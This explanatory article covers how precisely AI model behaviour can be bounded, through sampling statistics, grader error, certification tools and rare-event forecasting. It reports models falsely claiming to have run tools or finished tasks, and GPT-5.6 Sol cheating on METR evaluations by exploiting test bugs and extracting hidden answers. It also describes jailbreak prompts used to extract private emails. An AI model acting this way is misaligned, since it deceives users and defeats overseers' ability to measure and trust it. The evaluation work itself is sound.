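# Behavioural guarantees for AI systems: how precisely the conduct of large models can be predicted today

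## What a behavioural guarantee states

A behavioural guarantee is a claim that a given AI system will do a given thing at no more than a stated rate, in stated circumstances, with stated confidence. Developers, regulators and customers want such claims for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody can tell from a model's code what it will write. Evidence for a guarantee can come from samples of test responses, forecasts that developers check after release, mathematical proof, calculations from the model's internals, and theories of how training shapes conduct. These sources differ considerably in how precise a figure they give and in the assumptions needed to believe it.

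### From a prompt to a rate

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, its weights. It takes a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) represents this process as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over output texts.

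Chance therefore enters twice, because users send prompts that no one can list in advance, and the model then samples one of many possible responses. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers prompt x once. The rate for a whole product is the average of p(x) over all prompts, weighted by how often users send each one. A model that fails once in 10,000 tries on every prompt has a rate of 1 in 10,000, but so does a model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. The second model is much worse if an attacker can find the prompt that makes it fail.

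Developers first pre-train these networks to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights using example dialogues, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. Finally, the developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), tools such as web search or code execution, and often filters, each of which changes what users see.

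Before releasing a model, OpenAI reviews it with targeted evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and other checks, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Another OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual test prompts across the industry as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written ones and real ones that testers chose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each response shows the behaviour being tested. Developers publish many of the scores in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

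Hard prompts show how a model behaves under stress, but they are a poor guide to how often something happens in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of those on hate. Williams and colleagues found hateful output in 39 of 100,000 turns of real traffic, a rate roughly 150 times lower. That ratio can't be relied on to estimate real-traffic rates for other kinds of content. On extremism, the hard prompts produced no unsafe responses, while real traffic showed 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

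### The parts of the claim

Suppose an assistant falsely says it ran a tool, such as a web search, in 10 of every 100,000 replies. Few individual users would ever notice, but it would happen 100,000 times over a billion replies.

A full guarantee about this assistant could be that version 3, with its current system prompt and its search and code tools, will falsely claim to have run a tool in at most 10 of 100,000 turns of ordinary consumer chat during the four weeks after release, as judged by a fixed grader and with 95% confidence. Omitting any of these details would make the guarantee less precise.

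A guarantee needs to name the model version, because the rate of a behaviour can change between versions. Williams and colleagues tracked nearly this behaviour in ChatGPT traffic under the label "Lying About Tools", and counted 65 cases per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 206.8 with GPT-5.4. A customer who applied the GPT-5.2 rate to GPT-5.4 would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. Naming the weights is not enough to identify the system, since the same weights may well produce a different rate with a different system prompt or a less reliable search tool.

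The definition of the behaviour matters even more. "Lying About Tools" covers misstated tool outputs as well as invented ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 8.3 per 100,000 under a neighbouring label, for falsely telling the user that it is working in the background, and 259.1 under another, for falsely claiming to have finished a task. All of these are false reports about the model's own work, so a vendor who could pick the definition afterwards could improve the headline number thirtyfold. The definition also includes the grader, which in this study was another model, GPT-5 Thinking. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as the outputs of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect. If a grader misses half of all false claims and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 appears as 10.

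A behavioural guarantee also states a context distribution, which describes the inputs and settings in which people use the model and how often each occurs. The figures above come from a subset of ChatGPT use that excludes enterprise customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A bank that runs the same model weights on uploaded contracts therefore cannot assume the figures apply to its use.

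A guarantee has to state a limit on the rate, because a word like "rarely" could still allow 100,000 false claims. It also has to state a confidence level, since otherwise a tester who read 50 turns and found no failures could give the same guarantee as one who read five million.

People forget that a behavioural guarantee needs a period of validity. Williams and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, measuring GPT-5.4 from day 7 to day 21 after release. They had reason to be specific, because in earlier GPT-5 releases misbehaviour rates typically changed more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during those months complicate the comparison, so the drift should not be attributed to users alone. The cause makes little difference to the holder of a guarantee, because the rate has changed either way.

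### When the scoring rule decides the number

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the grader's instructions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test set has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the horizon with how long the model can keep running.

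METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had run on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

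METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

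The range of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other results, and the range of 13 to 11,400 hours excludes 11.3 hours. Each interval assumes one scoring rule and covers the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks and runs. It doesn't cover the uncertainty about which rule is right, even though the result here differs by a factor of more than 20 depending on the rule. METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts in METR's agent software and the exact wording of the tasks, not just on the model's weights.

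The same problem arises in the tool example, even though that example concerns misconduct and a time horizon measures ability. Suppose the assistant starts a search, the search times out, and the assistant reports "I looked this up and found nothing". Someone has to decide whether that counts as misconduct. If such cases are common, the decision could affect the count more than anything the developer does to the model, so it has to be written down before the counting starts.

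### Calibrated and precise

Claims are calibrated when the share that come true matches their stated confidence. If a tester states ranges at 95% confidence, about 95 in 100 of them should contain the true rate. A claim is precise when its range is narrow enough to guide a decision. A forecaster who always says "between 0 and 100%" with certainty is perfectly calibrated, but the range is too wide to guide any decision. Claims can also be precise but badly calibrated, as when a forecaster always says "between 9.9 and 10.1 in 100,000" with great confidence and is right one time in five.

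Calibration is a property of a series of claims. A single guarantee either holds or fails, so no one can judge a developer's "95%" without a track record. Even a good record can mislead. If 95 of 100 ranges contain the true rate and the five misses all concern deception, the developer is calibrated overall, but its ranges for deception, where reliability matters most, can't be trusted.

How precise a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. OpenAI expresses forecast errors as factors. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.5 is either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. Over a billion turns, that means forecasting 150,000 or 66,700 false tool claims when the true number is 100,000. This may be good enough for choosing between two chat assistants. If each failure deleted a customer's files, hardly anyone would care about the difference, because all three numbers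 would be far too high. Williams and colleagues call this kind of closeness "rate calibration". It differs from calibration as defined above because their forecasts are single numbers without stated confidence levels.

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" in another sense, which causes more confusion, to describe a model's confidence in its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues measure this confidence by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its share is 70%. Base models did remarkably well on this test. Post-training with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before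 answering. This is a problem because the assistants people use have usually had such post-training and often reason step by step.

But even a perfect score on that test would not show how the model behaves in the tool example. A model can accurately estimate how often it gets capital cities right and still report searches it never ran. Behavioural guarantees are claims people make about a model, so their calibration depends on the methods those people use.

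### Estimate, bound, forecast, proof

Suppose testers sample 100,000 turns and the grader flags 10 of them. The best estimate of the true rate is about 10 in 100,000, but the true rate could easily be higher.

A statistical upper bound tends to be further from the true failure rate than the observed rate is, but it is less likely to understate it. If the testers drew 100,000 turns independently from the context distribution and found ten failures, they can state with 95% confidence that the true rate does not exceed about 17 in 100,000. This result does not support the guarantee of "at most 10" at that confidence level, which would require no more than four failures in the same number of turns.

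The bound holds only for turns from the same source as the sample. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly states that statistical predictions from tests of ability extend to tasks from the same set, and that it is unclear how far they extend beyond it. It also stresses that a success gives a lower bound on ability, since a system that has done something can do it. Test results with no failures are less conclusive, because they lower the plausible failure rate without showing that the system cannot fail.

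A forecast describes how a model will behave in turns that have not happened yet. One way to produce a forecast is deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to real conversations that users had with an earlier model. After release, the developer can compare the predicted rate of a behaviour with the actual rate. Even a forecast based on a large sample can be wrong, because users may bring different requests to the new model, and collecting more of the old requests would not show how they will differ.

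A proof needs no confidence level, because it shows that a system meets a specification, a precisely written requirement, for every input in a stated set. This can be realistic for the ordinary software around the assistant. For example, engineers could try to prove that the interface displays a "searched the web" label only if the log contains a search. It is harder to prove that the assistant never falsely claims a search in plain English, because the proof would need a formula that covers every way of making the false claim. Developers can also combine several sorts of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

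### Grading the people who make the claims

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposed "prediction evaluations", which test whether developers understand their models by having them predict test results. In his main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model and submits its own test results. The regulator builds a further set of similar tests with more varied inputs, describes them in detail, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run them. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed on each test. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not know how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

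Chan recognises that the grading is hard to get right. Underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator will want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers would then learn to overestimate everything, making their predictions less informative, though not as empty as a forecast range of 0 to 100%. He suggests grading the reasoning along with the answers, and comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size.

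He also doubts that the exercise would be worth the effort. A developer that is unsure about its tests could run more of them instead of predicting the results. And if everybody predicts badly, grading one developer provides little information. Better grading also would not help with cases that no evaluator can stage, such as a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do damage. These may be the cases that matter most, and skill at predicting ordinary test results may not extend to them.

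Williams and colleagues cite the proposal, and their forecasts for GPT-5.4 come close to putting it into practice. They registered predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. The main difference from the proposal is that OpenAI designed the test, made the predictions and scored them itself.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field concerned with anticipating where AI systems will work and where they will fail. Its opening example is six self-driving systems that all have a 62.5% success rate. One gets worse as roads become more winding, another as fog thickens, and others fail in no discernible pattern. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the predictable systems are better because their owners know when not to use the car.

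The paper defines unpredictability, in its simplest case, as

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the request, s the system and u the user. V is the validity of the outcome, such as whether it was safe, and v is the value that occurs. A predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to V, and S is a penalty that is lowest on average when those probabilities match the true ones. F is the set of predictors that are feasible with the available resources. Q is the average penalty of the best predictor in F, and it can stay above zero even with unlimited resources. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast has an average squared error (the Brier score) of 0.21.

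This leads to the idea of a validity envelope, the largest part of the context distribution in which expected validity is high enough and prediction error low enough. A developer who cannot guarantee behaviour everywhere can guarantee it inside the envelope and decline to operate the system outside it. For example, if most false tool claims followed a search that timed out, the product could show a plain error message in those turns instead of a response from the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar experiment with GPT-3 models, now very old, on reformatting data. A small separate predictor rejected requests that it estimated had less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but using it required running the model on every request first.

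A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the paper's goal is good outcomes together with low Q. For behavioural guarantees, the averaging is the larger problem. In the tool example, a predictor that assigns zero probability to a false claim on every turn has a Brier score of 0.0001, and one that assigns the true rate scores 0.00009999. The scores are almost equal, although the first predictor misses 100,000 false claims in a billion turns.

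## Bounds from a finite number of tests

Suppose testers read 300 replies from the assistant that sometimes says it ran searches when it didn't, and they find no false claims. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would still get this result about three times in four. The testers can rule out high rates, because a high rate would have made this result unlikely.

### What clean trials show

Let p be the true rate, and assume that every trial is an independent draw from the context distribution. One trial is clean with probability 1 - p, so all n trials are clean with probability (1 - p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

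(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many systems. The probability that this particular assistant is under 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started, so it may not be 95%.

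Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra trials than showing that the failure rate is lower. Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n, so testers need about 50% more trials to keep the same bound. Lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many trials.

A clean-run test also rejects many systems that meet the guarantee. Guaranteeing at most 10 false claims in 100,000 turns takes about 30,000 clean turns. An assistant with a true rate of 5 in 100,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 turns without a false claim. Even at a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects a few failures should plan for a larger sample and a formula that allows for them.

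### When some trials fail

The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If x of n trials fail and α is the permitted error (0.05 for 95% confidence), the lower and upper ends solve

P(x or more failures in n trials, if the rate is p_low) = α/2

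P(x or fewer failures in n trials, if the rate is p_high) = α/2

Statisticians call the interval exact because both probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of failures in n independent trials. The interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, and usually somewhat more often.

This version is two-sided, meaning it splits the permitted error between the two ends of the interval. Ten failures in 100,000 turns give a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. The earlier bound of 17 per 100,000 for the same result is lower because it is one-sided. It replaces α/2 with α, which puts all the permitted error on the upper end, since a guarantee only needs an upper limit. With no failures, the two-sided upper bound is about 3.7/n, so 300 clean trials give 1.2%, compared with 1% for the one-sided bound. Comparing published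 bounds therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

It also helps to work out how many responses a bound is based on. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens in total and asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive. The grader, a short list of forbidden words, flagged nothing, and the upper bound was 26.4% in most settings, which corresponds to 12 responses. In another experiment with the same token limit, Llama 3.2 3B had upper bounds between 3.8% and 5.2%, which correspond to roughly 70 to 95 much shorter responses. The difference in bounds comes entirely from how many responses fitted within the limit, so a buyer cannot use it to judge which model is safer.

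Many evaluations use a bell curve instead of the binomial distribution, adding and subtracting about two standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a run with no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and 300 passed tests appear to prove that the system never fails.

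### Items that count for less than one

The formulas assume independent trials, and a test set can contain far fewer independent trials than items. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten rewordings each. If the assistant treats all rewordings of a template alike, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. When the dependence is weaker, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is the number of items divided by 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of items in a group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0.5, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the bound is 5.3%.

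Simulations suggest that such losses are realistic. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated results for 250 groups of related questions and found that allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times larger on average, depending on how strongly the questions were related. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a factor of 2.1 means that each question provided about a quarter as much information as an independent one. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites a 2024 result by Miller that the factor can exceed three when the calculation allows for repeated sampling of the same question.

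Repeated sampling can make a test look larger than it is. Thirty answers to each of 100 prompts make 3,000 responses, but if the assistant always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, only the number of prompts matters, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

Unfortunately, testers cannot estimate r when there are no failures, because they estimate it from the way failures bunch together. Software can also miss the dependence. The first version of the simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* used a standard regression model, which estimated the effect of the groups as zero without any warning. Clopper-Pearson doesn't solve the problem, because it also assumes independent items, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found no ready-made alternative for grouped data that avoids prior beliefs. The cautious solution is to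 count groups instead of items, so that 30 templates with no failures count as 30 trials.

### Many behaviours, and choices made afterwards

Developers usually want to limit many behaviours at once. If they state 20 separate bounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 64%, even if the errors are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For 20 behaviours, each bound then needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound for a run of n tests with no failures from about 3/n to about 6/n. Doubling the sample restores the original precision.

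Choosing what to report after seeing the results is harder to correct for, because outsiders don't know how many alternatives the developer tried. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system prompt on 300 fresh turns each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version shows no failures in its test is 63%. If the developer publishes only that version with its bound of 1%, the stated confidence is too high, even though each calculation is correct. Testing the chosen version on 300 new turns would solve the problem.

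The bound also comes out too low if testers watch the results as they arrive and stop when the interval looks favourable. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents this. When Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval as responses accumulated, it jumped whenever a harmful one appeared. Developers also can't repair a failure, rerun the same prompts and count the clean run as new evidence, because they have fitted the repair to those prompts.

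### A grader that is almost always right

The calculations so far assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies contain a false tool claim, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean replies. It then flags 9 of the 10 real cases and about 100 of the 99,990 clean replies. The measured rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate, and more than 90% of the flags are false alarms. Testing more replies narrows the confidence interval around the measured rate but does not correct this error.

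In principle they can subtract the error. If s is the share of real cases the grader catches and f is the share of clean replies it flags, the measured rate m satisfies

m = s·p + f·(1 - p), so p = (m - f) / (s - f)

With the exact values, the formula gives 10 per 100,000. Small errors in the false-alarm rate, f, change this estimate a lot, because f is ten times larger than the rate the testers want to find. If they took f to be 0.09% instead of 0.1%, they would estimate 21 per 100,000, and if they took it to be 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring f to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, would require about 384,000 replies that people had already confirmed to be clean.

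Having people check only the flagged replies takes much less work, because they read just 109 of the 100,000. This removes the false alarms but not the misses. To bound the number of misses directly, someone has to read replies that the grader passed, and the 3/n rule applies again. If 3,000 of those replies contain no false claims, the testers know only that the grader misses fewer than about 100 per 100,000, which is too loose to support a guarantee of 10 per 100,000. They could instead plant invented false claims and see how many the grader catches, but they would have to assume that real ones are as easy to spot.

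### Certifying language models with Lumos

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying what a test covers and calculating the bound. Its main contribution is to make the context distribution explicit. The user builds a graph (a network of nodes joined by edges) and assigns a weight to each node. A short program then picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and passes the response to a grader. After a set number of runs, Lumos computes a Clopper-Pearson interval or another bound the user has chosen.

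In a test of harmful conversations, each node in the graph is a question, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question, then moves twice to a neighbouring question it hasn't used yet. These three questions form one conversation, which succeeds only if all three answers are safe. The whole conversation counts as one trial, so its related turns don't inflate the sample size. A medical test uses a graph of over 100,000 nodes to fill in questions about which drug treats one disease but is dangerous in another. A fairness test sends the same request about a male and a female engineer and counts the pair as one trial.

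Test runs are independent only if every run starts from the same state and the grader does not remember earlier runs or change between them. If the grader is a language model, each judgement needs a fresh session. The independence assumption also fails if the vendor updates that model during the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues tried the method on two small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A driving simulator produced road scenes, and the models answered questions such as "Is a right turn possible?" The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, each based on 200 samples according to the paper.

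| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | Llava-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Object recognition | Llava-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Object recognition | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

These intervals, though wide, show that something is badly wrong. But a sample of 200 could not support a strong guarantee, because even 200 correct answers would leave a two-sided upper bound of 1.8% on the error rate. The paper gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather as 83.2%, which would be 166.4 correct answers out of 200, so the sample size for that figure was probably different.

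The most striking result depends on the definition of unsafe behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's answers on right turns in the rain as unsafe at least 90% of the time. But the road in those scenes is always clear, and the example they print is a refusal to turn because of poor visibility, which is wrong under the specification but hardly dangerous. Llava's braking score in clear weather is more worrying, because in at least one scene the model advised driving on towards a visible barrier.

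In a second experiment, the team tried to extract private email addresses using prompts with random jailbreak instructions (text meant to override a model's safety training). Lumos used BEAVER, a program that calculates limits on the probability of a leak for each prompt. Averaged over ten tests, the bounds on the chance of a leak from Qwen-3 4B were 24% and 48%. When the team instead sampled one response per prompt, the interval was 1% to 6%. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the sampled responses reflect only the model's default way of choosing tokens, whereas BEAVER's limits cover all possible outputs. A user with the default settings faces something like the lower range, and a guarantee that didn't specify those settings would be ambiguous by a factor of at least four.

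Lumos leaves its users to supply an accurate grader and choose the weights in the graph. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the grader's accuracy, and treat better graders as a separate research question. If the programmer sets the weights so that half the scenes contain a barrier, the certificate holds for roads where barriers are that common, and a change of context can make it irrelevant.

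### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A target of one failure in a million is modest by aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate such reliability for complex software before it goes into use.

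Their argument starts from the observation that programs fail when particular combinations of inputs trigger design faults, not because they wear out. Engineers can often test a physical structure under a load heavier than it will ever carry and infer that it can bear normal loads. This inference works only if behaviour changes smoothly with stress, and the behaviour of software generally doesn't. Testers therefore have little choice but to run the program in realistic conditions and count failures.

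The next premise is that counting takes too long. Suppose failures arrive at a constant average rate and the observer begins with no knowledge of it. After t0 hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

When t = t0, this probability is one half. To have an even chance of running another 10^9 hours without failure, the program must already have run without failure for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, testers would wait on average over a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

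Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 time units, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and estimated that reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to find.

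The final premise is that other evidence can't fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is 11/12, far below the certainty required. Backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description that may not match the real product and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining such evidence raises confidence, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement. They think a developer could reach 10^-9 and not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

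In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made a similar argument about self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes their approach as using classical confidence statements, the same kind as the 3/n rule. If human drivers cause, say, one death per 100 million miles, then under this rule a self-driving car must drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that it is no worse.

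For language models, the strength of the argument depends on how long each trial takes. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a day in use, but takes only 0.1 seconds to test on each input, could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing. Chat assistants are closer to this case than to flight control, because developers can run thousands of conversations in parallel and a large company could probably afford 3 million test replies. Agents that work for an hour at a time are harder to test. Three million one-hour tasks would occupy 10,000 machines for 12.5 days and, at an assumed $10 per task, cost $30 million.

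Faster testing doesn't remove the other assumptions. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the main doubts had moved to the software that runs the tests and to the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. A language model's grader is such an oracle. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean replies, 3 million clean replies produce 3,000 flags, and the testers can't claim a failure rate of one in a million without checking every flag.

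In the same article they denied setting a universal limit such as 10^-4. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. For cases where the evidence falls short, they advised in 1993 that the software's surroundings be designed so that it doesn't have to be so reliable. For example, an agent that needs separate approval before it deletes files could be acceptable with a much higher error rate than one that deletes them without approval.

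### Adding what is known beforehand

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express their beliefs about its failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few people can justify one. The prior can also determine the conclusion almost entirely. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the software is required to have a median time to failure of 10^6 hours, but the test lasts only 10^3 hours. To conclude that the software is good enough, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

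*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the partial knowledge they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that knowledge gives the least favourable conclusion.

A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value p. If all n trials are clean, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, because a system that barely breaks the limit is the hardest bad system to detect. The confidence in the claim after testing is then at least

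θ(1 - ε)^n / [θ(1 - ε)^n + (1 - θ)(1 - p)^n]

Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most one in a million, and ε is one in 10 million. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the rate is at most ε needs about 830,000 clean trials to reach 95% confidence in the claim. The 3/n rule requires 3 million, but the comparison is rough because its "95%" has a different meaning. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3.3 million trials, which is no improvement on the 3/n rule. One who starts at 94% needs only about 214,000, but had almost all of that confidence before testing began. For the aviation requirement of 10^-9 per hour, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10^-10 still needs about 95,000 years of failure-free testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers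 applying the method to self-driving cars have also identified cases in which road testing cannot show the desired reliability.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also use evidence that a program has no faults at all. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini favoured collecting such evidence, which may be realistic for a small program with a strong proof. It is much less realistic for a language model that samples its responses because, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, the probability of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training.

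Other extensions fit language models better. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that trials are independent by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes staged deployment. A developer begins with limited use, where a failure can do less harm, and expands as safe operation justifies stronger predictions about the next period. This reduces the risk while evidence is scarce, but it doesn't make the evidence accumulate faster.

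The same paper covers methods that carry evidence from one version of a system to the next. Some of them assume that the change was an improvement. For language models, that assumption needs checking each time. For example, the recorded rate of "Lying About Tools" in ChatGPT traffic tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an assessor who had used the older model's record as a prior for the newer one would have been too confident before testing began.

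## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in tests

A model that passes all n tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, and a popular assistant answers far more prompts than anyone can test. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure directly. They measure something easier to observe and calculate the rate from it.

A behaviour can have the same low overall rate because a few prompts always trigger it or because every prompt has a tiny chance of triggering it. The chance that a given prompt x triggers the behaviour is called its elicitation probability, p(x). If the prompts are rare, evaluators need to estimate how p(x) varies across prompts, whereas if the responses are rare, they need to estimate p(x) for a single prompt that might take a million rollouts (complete responses) to produce the behaviour once. Most real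 behaviours probably involve some of each.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used a few hundred test prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among tens of thousands would elicit a given behaviour.

The method uses information that a yes-or-no test result discards. If a model refuses 100 harmful requests, the tester records 100 identical passes, although one request may have had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding and another a 1 in a billion chance. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling any responses. This probability is only a proxy for the chance of a harmful response, because a model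 can give the same information in many other words.

They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = -log(-log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the highest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family. In that case, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

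log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

ψ_n = -(log n + b)/a, and p_n = exp(-exp(-ψ_n))

This makes -log p_n a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies -log p_n by the same factor.

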